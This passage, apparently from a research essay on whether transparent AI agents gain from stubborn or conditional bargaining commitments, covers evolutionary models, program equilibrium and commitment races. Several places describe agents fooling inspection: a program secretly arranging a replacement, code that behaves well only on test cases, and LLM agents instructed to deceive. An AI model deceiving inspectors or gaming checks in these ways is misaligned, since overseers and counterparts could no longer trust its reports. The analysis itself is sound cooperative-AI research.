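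*How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) describes the stable populations in more detail. More than half of the agents always demand exactly half, and the rest are flexible. Each agent earns 0.5, whichever type it meets. A greedy newcomer earns nothing from the agents that always demand half, so it can earn only from the flexible ones. If it demands nearly everything, it earns almost 1 from each of them, so flexible agents must make up less than half of the population to keep it out. If it demands only 0.7, it can be kept out when about 29 per cent of the population always demands half.

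Ellingsen's result therefore supports the claim that visible inflexibility succeeds, since most of the population ends up unable to make a concession. It gives less support to the claim that greed succeeds, because the inflexible agents that do well aren't greedy, and they protect the flexible minority from agents that are. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, summarise Ellingsen as finding that preferences for aggressive bargaining can survive. If "aggressive" means demanding more than half, Ellingsen finds this only when the size of the surplus is sufficiently uncertain. Sophisticated agents then survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some bargains end in conflict.

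A defender of the view can reply that real bargainers are usually unsure how much there is to divide. Two companies forming a joint venture don't know what it will earn, and an AI system that handled thousands of different deals would often face similar uncertainty.

The fair outcome may also be fragile. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 periods, with demands in steps of a tenth and a 1 per cent chance that an agent switched to a random strategy whenever it updated. When all agents were obstinate, the population quickly settled on an equal split and stayed close to it. When the simulation also allowed flexible agents, there were repeated spells of disagreement. One possible reason is that fair obstinate agents and flexible agents earn the same while everyone splits evenly, so flexible agents can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, an agent does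 better by demanding more than half. Dawid and Dermietzel also describe earlier simulations by Carpenter, which reached the equal split only with some minimum share of fair obstinate agents.

It isn't clear how agents in Ellingsen's model learn each other's strategies. Dawid and Dermietzel note that Ellingsen refers to truthful communication but does not describe it. This is a large gap when the bargainers are people, because they have a strong incentive to lie about how firm they are. Readable software might fill it.

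### Human signals and human mimics

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1987 that emotions can act as commitments. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating can be trusted with an opportunity to cheat, and someone with a fierce temper may take revenge even when doing so leaves him worse off. Faces, voices and habits give other people imperfect clues to these dispositions. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) identifies the two drivers of success in Frank's model as the power to commit and the ability to identify other committed people.

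If a signal of someone's preferences brings a reward, others have reason to fake it. Heller and Mohlin credit this objection to a 2001 paper by Larry Samuelson. A mimic can signal that it likes to cooperate and then defect, so it benefits from seeming cooperative without having to cooperate. Heller and Mohlin also quote a later survey in which Arthur Robson and Samuelson point out that signals such as tightened lips and flashing eyes are themselves products of evolution. Such signals may not stay honest, since mimicry is common among animals and some people make their living by misleading others about their intentions. Robson and Samuelson consider the indirect evolutionary approach incomplete until its models explain how preferences, signals and reactions to signals evolve together.

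In the worked bargain, flexible agents have a strong incentive to fake stubbornness. In the population with *p* = 1, 60 per cent of agents are flexible, 40 per cent insist on 0.7 and both types earn 0.42. A flexible agent that could look exactly like a stubborn one would get 0.7 from every flexible agent it met and accept 0.3 from every stubborn one. It would average 0.54, well above 0.42. Mimics would therefore multiply until looking stubborn was only weak evidence of being stubborn, and flexible agents would stop yielding to the agents that really were.

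In Heller and Mohlin's model, the ability to deceive evolves along with preferences. Greater sophistication is costly but gives an agent some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents about what it wants and what it will do. If the deception fails, both agents see each other's true preferences. The effective cost of deception is the cost of sophistication divided by the chance that deception succeeds. For a broad class of games, an efficient outcome is stable only if this effective cost exceeds what an agent could gain by unilaterally departing from that outcome.

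In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, defecting against a cooperator raises an agent's payoff from 3 to 4. If the necessary sophistication lowers its payoff by 0.3 and works half the time, the loss per success is 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1, so cooperation isn't stable. If inspection reduced the success rate to one in ten, the loss per success would be 3 and cooperation would be stable. Anything that makes an AI system's preferences hard to fake would therefore protect honest cooperation as well as honest stubbornness. Heller and Mohlin also find that only efficient outcomes are stable, as Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found for observable preferences.

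Stubbornness also differs from Frank's trustworthiness in that people avoid a partner who always takes 70 per cent but seek out one they can trust. In the worked bargain, agents meet at random and can't leave. If they could choose their partners and see each other's types, flexible agents would deal with each other and get 0.5, while stubborn ones would be left with one another and get nothing. Wang and Wu model such a choice of partners. One successful kind of agent in their model values only interactions with its own type and maximises the total payoff within each such pair. These agents do at least as well as any competitor, even when types are hidden, because they have good reason to find each other.

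The case for stubbornness is therefore strongest when the other party cannot deal with anyone else. Two states that share a border have to settle disputes over it with each other, and a company that needs a licence for a particular patent has to deal with its owner. Highly capable AI systems that represented a few powerful states or firms could be in the same position. In a market with many suppliers, an AI system that published its refusal to compromise would mainly help customers avoid it.

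### What posing does to real stubbornness

Models of *reputational bargaining* look more closely at flexible people who pose as stubborn. Roger Myerson introduced the idea in 1991, and Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed it in 2000. Sanktjohanser (2020) explains their standard model in *Optimally Stubborn*. Two players each demand a share of a surplus. If the shares add up to more than 1, both wait until one accepts the other's terms, and the surplus loses value as they wait. Each player is probably rational and can give in at any time, but may be a stubborn type that never will. Neither player can see which type the other is.

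A rational player chooses which stubborn demand to imitate and how long to keep up the act. Gradually lowering his demand would show that he is flexible, because a stubborn type would never do so. Myerson saw that once a player shows this, while his opponent may still be stubborn, he might as well concede completely. So both players hold out, except that one of them may give in immediately with some probability. After that, each concedes at a constant rate, just fast enough to make the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. By some definite date, every rational player has conceded, and anyone still holding out must be stubborn.

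Suppose that 10 per cent of players are stubborn, that they all demand 0.7 of the deal, and that the deal loses 1 per cent of its value each week. Rational players copy the demand. A player who waits another week loses 1 per cent of the 0.3 he could get by conceding, or 0.003. If the other player concedes, he gets 0.7 instead of 0.3, a gain of 0.4. He therefore does equally well by waiting or conceding if the other's chance of conceding is 0.75 per cent a week. At that rate, half of the disputes are still going after 46 weeks, and it takes almost six years before only the stubborn players are left.

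On average, the rational players gain nothing by waiting. Each expects 0.30, the same as he would have had by conceding at the start. A stubborn player expects slightly less, about 0.299, because he sometimes meets another stubborn player and can't accept the 0.30 even after six years. While types remain hidden, no stubborn player can do better than a flexible one making the same demand, because the flexible player can copy everything he does and can also give in.

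Now let everyone see everyone else's type. A flexible player facing a stubborn one accepts 0.3 immediately, and two flexible players split evenly.

| Average payoff | Types hidden | Types visible |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible player | 0.300 | 0.480 |
| Stubborn player | 0.299 | 0.630 |

Both flexible and stubborn players gain from transparency, since nobody wastes years pretending to be stubborn, but stubborn players gain far more. This is the best argument that transparency would change the value of stubbornness. Flexible players could share the benefits of stubbornness without accepting its risks as long as they could hide their flexibility, and inspection would end that.

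How much concealment hurts flexible players depends on which stubborn types exist. In Abreu and Gul's model, if stubborn players are rare but some of them demand exactly half, equally patient rational players can each guarantee about 0.5, with almost no delay. Sanktjohanser also describes work by Abreu and Rajiv Sethi, who let evolution determine the stubborn types. They found that if one stubborn demand survives, its complement must survive too. A population with agents that insist on 0.7 would also contain agents that insist on 0.3.

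In these models, a stubborn type can't choose its demand. The later version of the paper, Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* (2025), lets it choose, but it still can't retreat afterwards. In one example, a tenth of players are stubborn, and both types randomise between demanding a third and demanding four fifths. Rational players demand four fifths 62 per cent of the time. Only about 12 per cent of the players who make that demand are stubborn, so the demand is usually a bluff.

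Sanktjohanser finds that when stubborn players are rare, either type can end up with any feasible payoff, depending on what players believe about each demand. When stubborn players are common, players either agree immediately or face very long delays. A stubborn player who can choose its demand also has a reason for restraint that a flexible one lacks. A flexible player can ask for too much and concede later, but a stubborn player who asks for too much gets no deal if the other player is also stubborn. Someone who designed an AI system that could never back down would have the same reason to choose its demand carefully.

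Sanktjohanser's main human example is Theresa May, who as British prime minister set public "red lines" for the Brexit negotiations. Retreating from them risked serious political damage in Parliament and within her party. Such leaders usually know more about that damage than their counterparts do, so their counterparts have to guess how firm the red lines are. In principle, an inspector with access to an AI negotiator's weights could look there for evidence of how firm its position is.

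### Opening a machine to inspection

Several researchers expect machines to be easier to read than people. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, observe that software agents and human institutions can increasingly view each other's internal programming, as when one company reads another's bylaws. According to the description of Clifton's talk *Open-source learning* (2019), AI systems are much more transparent to one another than humans are, because they can share information about the reward functions that drive their actions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* lists the abilities to make credible commitments and to model other agents among the features of bargaining that machine intelligence may change.

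The difference is partly one of scale, because every copy of an AI model has the same weights. What an inspector learns from one copy applies to all copies running under the same instructions, whereas a close study of one human negotiator reveals little about her replacement. An AI negotiator also doesn't have to reveal all its workings. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that an AI system could commit itself by deploying a subagent bound to auditable instructions. The subagent could be simple enough for an opponent to check even if the system behind it was not. It resembles Schelling's messenger, who can't change his orders, except that the other side can verify the subagent's orders.

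Leskelä gives reasons to expect the opposite. Humans share an evolutionary history and have strong adaptations for social coordination. AI systems trained separately, by different methods, would lack the natural transparency this gives humans, and humans might be better at showing honesty. An inspector who can interpret some of an agent's decisions may also still be unable to verify what it will do in a particular bargain, especially if the agent is more capable than the inspector.

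Leskelä considers some ways around this. Several AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, whose only task would be to check commitments, though running it might use more resources than the resulting deals would gain. Trust could also pass through an intermediary. If A can read B because they share components, and B knows C from long experience, then B can vouch for each to the other. Either method could raise *p* even if most systems still could not read one another directly.

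Without measurements of *p*, the claim that people are below the threshold and machines above it remains a guess. But stubbornness may be an advantage even if some systems are not readable. Consider the population in which 10 per cent of players are stubborn and all types start out hidden. A stubborn player that opens itself to inspection raises its average payoff from 0.299 to 0.630, because every flexible opponent now concedes at once. A flexible player that opens itself up alone still gets 0.30. It has to concede, because its opponents know it can and it doesn't know whether they can. Stubborn players therefore have the stronger reason to go first. Once they have all opened up, anyone who refuses inspection must be flexible, so flexible players can no longer pass as stubborn, even though none of them has agreed to inspection.

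This argument works only if a flexible system can't pass inspection as a stubborn one. Leskelä points out that an agent might secretly change something in its environment before it makes itself readable. For instance, it could arrange for another program to replace it if the opponent had not given way by a certain date. An inspector who read only the agent's own code would see a refusal to concede and take the agent for a stubborn one.

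## The case that readable agents do better with conditional commitments

The flexible agents in the worked bargain can read their opponents perfectly, but they use that knowledge only to give way. An agent that can read code could also use its own code to commit in advance to refusing any deal with a program that won't compromise. A designer who expected this would have less reason to build a stubborn program. On this view, mutual inspection mainly benefits agents that make conditional commitments.

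### Programs that read each other

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. As before, the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program, which reads the other's program before it acts.

Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This requires only that a program can be both run as instructions and read as a file by other programs, an idea Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) report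 in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Howard and McAfee had already proposed equivalent programs.

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile, because if two programmers write the same rule but one adds an extra space, their programs defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues' program, FairBot, instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

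When two FairBots meet, each one's action depends on the other's, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, determines which one occurs. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement S is true if S is provable, then the system can prove S itself.

If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and the statement is true. The proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates. The argument depends on what the programs do and not on how their code looks, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages.

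FairBot has unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch and colleagues study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs up to a fixed length. Two DUPOCs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. A related agent, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs with a high limit defect against each other, even though each cooperates by default, because Löb's theorem also applies to the statement "both defect".

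In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other, so by symmetry they must take opposite actions. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. People who had read every line of these programs could easily have guessed wrong about all three pairings. Schelling's condition that the other side must understand a commitment is therefore hard to meet even when the commitment is a few lines long.

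Proofs are also impractical when the opponent is a large neural network. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a method that runs the opponent's program instead. If two programs always simulated each other, the simulations would never end. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. If the probability is 5 per cent, two such programs go through an average of 20 runs until one cooperates unconditionally, and every run above it copies the cooperation. An opponent that always defects gets a payoff of 4 in 5 per cent of games and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.15, much less than a cooperator gets.

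With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the process might never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by having each program draw a random depth and assign a smaller depth to every program it simulates. The simulated programs can't tell that they are in a simulation, so they can't be written to cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

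### Equilibria with unequal shares

Mutual cooperation is only one of many program equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a *folk theorem*, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it by acting independently, with or without randomising, and each player gets at least his minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he responds as well as he can.

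Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's program always cooperates with Ben's, while Ben's tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate with Ann's. Each program defects against any other program. Ann gets 1.5 on average and Ben gets 3.5. If Ann changes her program, Ben's will defect and she will get at most 1, the minimax payoff, so the unequal arrangement is an equilibrium.

The range is even wider in bargaining. The players get nothing if they fail to agree, so any division of the surplus meets both conditions. One program could demand 0.7 of the surplus while the other accepted 0.3 from that program and refused anything less, and neither player could gain by switching programs. The same holds if the shares are reversed, split evenly, or split 0.99 to 0.01. Even two programs that each demanded everything would be in equilibrium, because neither player could gain by changing only its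 own program.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium however much the programs can learn about each other. A player can always submit a program that ignores the other side's code. If giving way was the opponent's best response in the original game, it is still the best response to such a program. Transparency thus adds equilibria to the bargaining game, but it doesn't remove the one in which a stubborn side takes 0.7 and the other accepts 0.3.

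Neither the folk theorem nor the efficiency result for observable preferences identifies which of these equilibria will occur. Efficiency doesn't determine how the surplus is divided, since a 70–30 split is as efficient as an even split. Finding out which programs spread requires putting them in a population with other programs.

### A program with a floor

In the worked bargain with *p* = 1, the population settles at 60 per cent flexible and 40 per cent stubborn agents, and both types earn 0.42. We can add a program that takes 0.7 from agents that yield, splits evenly with its own kind and never accepts less than half. It resembles the program in DiGiovanni's example of Alice and Bob, which demands more only if it can prove that the other side will give in. The table shows what each type earns against each opponent.

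| | Against flexible | Against stubborn | Against the floor program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stubborn | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor program | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

A single copy of the floor program earns 0.7 from each flexible agent it meets and nothing from the others. Flexible agents make up 60 per cent of the population, so it averages 0.42, the same as everyone else. Copies gain an advantage once they are common enough to meet one another, because they then split the surplus evenly. If they make up 10 per cent of the population and the other types keep their original proportions, the floor program earns 0.428, flexible agents earn 0.408 and stubborn ones earn 0.378.

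The floor program keeps spreading until every agent uses it. It earns as much as the stubborn type does against stubborn and flexible agents, and more against other floor programs. It also earns more than the flexible type whenever stubborn agents make up less than 40 per cent of the population, which is true from the moment the floor program enters. Once every agent uses it, each earns 0.5. A stubborn newcomer would then earn nothing and a flexible one would earn 0.3, so neither type can come back.

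The refusal to accept less than half is essential. The earlier newcomer, which accepted 0.3 from stubborn agents but otherwise followed the same rules, would drive out the flexible agents but not the stubborn ones. The population would again be 40 per cent stubborn, and everyone would earn 0.42 again. If that newcomer also yields to the floor program, the floor program can enter and take over as before.

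Taking 0.7 from flexible agents is less appealing, but it matters too. A program that split evenly with them would average only 0.3 when it was rare, so it couldn't spread in the original population. If it became universal anyway, flexible agents could multiply by chance alongside it, as they could alongside Ellingsen's fair obstinate agents. Once flexible agents made up more than about 71 per cent of the population, a stubborn newcomer could spread.

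Barasz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma. They consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since FairBot could get more by defecting. Their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

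In the prisoner's dilemma, a program loses nothing by punishing a defector, because defecting is already the best response to defection. In the bargain, the best response to a stubborn agent is to accept 0.3, but the floor program gives up that 0.3 every time it meets one. In return, it gets a population in which stubbornness brings no advantage. A program that always chose the best response to its current opponent would never make this sacrifice, so cooperation between programs in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence about bargaining with stubborn agents.

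This brings the two views closer together, because the program that survives is conditional in most of what it does but inflexible in refusing to take less than half. Transparency helps agents that visibly can't be made to accept less than some floor, but the floor can't be 0.7 for everyone, since two agents that demanded that much could never reach a deal with each other. The floor also doesn't have to be a permanent goal. Someone could revise it between bargains, as long as nobody could lower it during one.

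### How transparent the programs must be

The floor program has to distinguish other floor programs from flexible and stubborn opponents. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much programs need to know about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 3 and a lone cooperator lost 1. Eight programs competed, including DUPOC, CUPOD, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector.

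With full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups: those where players always cooperate, those where they always defect, and those where a mixture of programs produces mutual cooperation 61 per cent of the time. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least one ninth.

In simulated populations of eight programs, where programs that earned more became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully, whatever its starting mix. DUPOC usually survived alongside the unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat program, since all three earn the same once they meet only one another. With ten programs, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If they are the opposite of what the main analysis assumes, 95.9 per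 cent of populations with eight programs reach full cooperation.

To study partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a signal that narrowed down which of the eight it might be facing. A program cooperated if, given the signal, its opponent was likely enough to be one it would normally cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. This measure differs from *p*, the chance of learning everything.

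When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signal reflected how opponents behaved, every population defected if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty and cooperated if it removed 48 per cent. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence cooperated once the signal removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, or 7 per cent if it was based on the text of their code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

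In the worked bargain, visibly stubborn demands also had a threshold for becoming profitable, at *p* = 0.71, so more transparency can help both stubborn demands and conditional cooperation. The two thresholds come from different games and use different measures, so they can't show which kind of commitment would become profitable first as AI systems grew easier to read.

The content of the signal matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, the only stable outcomes, leaving aside randomised choices, are those of the original game. For example, if an opponent can check a program only on a fixed list of test cases, its owner can substitute one that behaves well on the list and defects elsewhere. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma then disappears. Unequal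 divisions in the bargaining game remain possible because they are equilibria even when no one can read code. Cooperation through conditional rules therefore needs more trustworthy inspection than unequal bargains do, although poor inspection would leave it unclear which side should give way.

### Language models as readers and writers of code

Until recently, few programs could analyse an unfamiliar opponent's code well enough to use it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code. The top three programs did not use their opponents' code and played randomly.

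Language models can now do some of this analysis. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested them in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* on 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names and comments hidden, and 84 per cent with every variable name scrambled as well. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

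Newer models may do better, but judging by the earlier figures on false alarms, a 12 per cent error rate on short programs would probably already matter in the bargain. The task was also easy, with a single cooperative opponent, whereas a bargaining program has to work out how its opponent would respond to several different demands.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs that played two games against each other. The model could see the opponent's previous program and the results so far before writing its next one. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players collected coloured coins on a grid. Taking a coin of either colour earned a player 1 point, but taking one of the opponent's colour also took 2 points from the opponent.

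The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints in their code, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. The honest agents' programs relied heavily on countermeasures and sometimes copied the opponent directly. This modestly supports the view that readable code limits the gains from exploitation, though the evidence comes from ten runs of each pairing with a single model. None of the agents was told to stick to a demand whatever happened.

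Glass used strategies written in English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either split them equally with the other player or keep them all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Every strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including itself. Each additional unit adds less to a player's payoff, so the recipient gains about five times as much from an equal split as the dictator loses.

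Nine strategies took part. Under Glass's scoring rule, Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it, finished first and earned about 59. The two strategies that came last act the same way whoever the other player is. Generous always shares and earned about 48, while Selfish never shares and earned about 40. Only Generous shared with Selfish.

Glass found the same weakness that affected the kinder program in the bargain. When no exploiters are left, unconditional sharers earn as much as conditional ones and can multiply by chance, which makes exploitation profitable again. One solution is to take from anyone who would share with an exploiter. Another is to treat each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer. These solutions conflict because a strategy that follows the first takes from unconditional sharers, so a strategy that follows the second will punish it.

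The results don't transfer easily to bargaining. A dictator who refuses to share with a selfish player keeps all 60 units, so he gains by punishing, whereas the floor program loses 0.3 when it refuses a stubborn opponent's terms. Glass also chose the nine strategies himself, and a strategy's score depends on which others are in the tournament. A direct test of the two views would put stubborn demands and floors of various heights into a game in which both sides lose if they fail to agree.

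All these experiments used strategies that a reader could follow. The weights of a neural network are much harder for another agent to use, partly because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), language models therefore write each agent's strategy as a short program that another model can read and respond to. A developer could use the same method to build the auditable subagent that the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested.

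### Revealing information on conditions

Conditional rules can also govern what an agent reveals. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first proposes a division, and if the second rejects it, they go to war. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. If it thinks this unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong opponent will refuse. If the second country is strong after all, they fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid.

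The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. But the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and the first country would then attack there. Without inspection, the first country wouldn't risk attacking either place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and fight. This limits the earlier argument that an agent must be flexible if it refuses inspection, since it might be firm and have something else to protect.

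DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side commit to revealing its information only if the other side has made a suitable commitment. For example, the second country could commit to allow inspection if the first had committed to accept the agreed division and not to attack. Otherwise, the second would reveal nothing and punish the first. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome in which each side expects at least as much as it would get under punishment.

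Conditional commitments could weaken Ellingsen's argument that greedy stubbornness can survive when the size of the surplus is uncertain. If one side knows the size, a conditional commitment might let that side prove it safely. But when two companies are equally unsure what a joint venture will earn, neither has anything to reveal, and Ellingsen's argument still applies.

Reading an agent's source code might expose its private information before it agrees to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its secrets. Alternatively, copies of the two agents could inspect each other inside a secure box that would release only what their commitments allowed and delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more. Each side would also have to show that the code it shared controlled its behaviour. DiGiovanni and Clifton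 wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems of the time had the necessary transparency and commitment abilities.

Even with these abilities, two agents may disagree about which outcome is fair. Suppose one company spent 0.2 preparing a deal that will produce 1. Its program might insist on recovering that cost and splitting the rest evenly, which would give it 0.6. The other company's program might insist on half the total, or 0.5. Each program can read the other's rule and see the reasoning behind it, but the demands add up to 1.1, so there is no deal.

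## The case that visible commitments lead to races and failed bargains

Although the two companies with different ideas of fairness could read each other's programs, each had fixed its own before reading the other's. They would have reached a deal if one of them had waited, but visible commitments discourage waiting. If agents give way to the commitments they see, each wants to commit before it has seen anyone else's, and some of these early commitments will clash.

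### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2019) applies this argument to agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to credible threats, because conceding is then its best option. The flexible agents in the worked bargain are like this. Among such agents, the first to commit can largely control what the others do.

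Which agent commits "first" depends on what each knew when it committed, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday, unaware that a rival committed on Monday, has not been influenced by the rival's commitment.

All agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later they end up at war.

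The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two standard formulas for dividing a surplus, and they can give different answers. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, but the second agent can use at most 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, so each agent gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, so the first gets 66.7 and the second gets 33.3. If the first agent insists on 66.7 and the second on 50, their demands total 116.7 units, and each considers the other a bully.

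One objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that a code change could commit an AI for life, that others could verify this commitment more easily than a person's, and that reputation might restrain an AI less than it restrains people. A more capable agent might foresee the disaster, but agents face pressure to commit before they become that capable. Kokotajlo describes these claims as "weakly held" and does not estimate how often such clashes would happen.

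### The delay before others can verify a commitment

The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Verifying a lock takes time, so both AIs may commit to the demand before either discovers that the other has done so. This delay lowers *p* even if the eventual inspection is perfectly accurate.

Racing to commit first makes a verification delay more dangerous. Suppose that verification takes five days and that each AI plans to lock in its demand at a random moment over 100 days, unless it has already verified the other's lock. They clash about 10 per cent of the time, leaving both with nothing, and each gets 0.45 of the resource on average. If one AI locks in at the start while the other keeps to its plan, it clashes only 5 per cent of the time and otherwise gets 0.6, for an average of 0.57. Both AIs have this reason to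 move earlier, and if both pick a random moment in the first ten days, they clash 75 per cent of the time.

The race to commit has a limit, because an AI that is sure its rival will commit at the start does better to wait and accept 0.4. The choice of whether to commit blind is itself a game of Chicken. Suppose both AIs make that choice at the start and split evenly if neither commits. If the demand is 60 per cent, then in the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits 20 per cent of the time and they clash in 4 per cent of cases. They clash in 16 per cent of cases if the demand is 70 per cent, and in 64 per cent if it is 90 per cent. So the race does little damage when demands are modest and the agents predict each other well.

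An AI could try to avoid the clash by demanding 60 per cent unless it verifies that its rival has made an incompatible commitment. This exception would make the AI flexible again, and the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that it would help, because a rival that expected the AI to back down could exploit it by demanding more.

### Choosing not to look

DiGiovanni's June 2026 model describes how agents might get into this position. It divides their interaction at a time T, when each first knows which single program the other has committed to. After T they bargain by reporting their demands and what each will do if talks fail. They either agree or lock in incompatible demands, in which case each does what it said it would.

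Before T, an agent can commit, open or close a channel for learning about the other agent's commitments, or prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. A commitment can be partial, ruling out some programs without settling on one. For example, an agent might hand its remaining decisions to a successor built to follow a particular decision theory. It would gain some of the advantage of committing early and could leave the details until it knew more.

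In the evolutionary models, observability (*p*) is a property of the population, but the channel lets an agent lower it on purpose. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni explains why an agent might want to. Suppose Alice registers her program on a server that Bob can consult, and the program can tell whether he did. If Bob looks, he probably intends to adapt to what he finds, so Alice has a reason to make her program demand more if he looks. Bob can avoid a clash by looking, but he will probably get worse terms. If he commits without looking, he risks a clash.

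Flexible agents can remove the gain from stubbornness by refusing to inspect other agents' programs. In the worked bargaining example, stubborn agents earn only from flexible agents that recognise them, so they would earn nothing if every flexible agent stopped looking. But this refusal is itself a commitment, and it deters stubbornness only if others know about it. A flexible agent would have to prove its ignorance, which may be harder than proving what its program does, because it would have to show that it had no other source of information. And if both sides refuse to look, they may unknowingly commit to incompatible demands.

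The 4 per cent clash rate depends on the assumption that the AIs would be in equilibrium. DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect this of AI bargainers. Their behaviour in earlier, smaller dealings may be a poor guide to one high-stakes bargain, and an agent that deliberately stays ignorant gives up the information it needs to predict its rival. Agents that reason in nearly the same way might still reach compatible demands if each treated its own choice as evidence of the other's. DiGiovanni expects such accurate prediction only within clusters of similar agents. Copies of one AI model might form such a cluster, but rival developers' systems might not.

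DiGiovanni's model doesn't estimate how often bargains would fail. It also leaves out reputation, private information and the strategic choices of human developers, who might not let a system commit without knowing what the other side has committed to.

### When the ability to simulate an opponent helps

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can pay to run the other's program in advance and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, a saver considers letting a company's AI manage $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company share a profit of $50,000. If it isn't, the company takes everything. Without simulation, she expects to lose her money, so she declines.

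If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, then in one equilibrium she does so five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle, cheap enough simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both players, except in games with certain ties in the payoffs.

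In bargaining, the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. Their commitment game has the following payoffs, with the simulator's first.

| | Other player goes left | Other player goes right |
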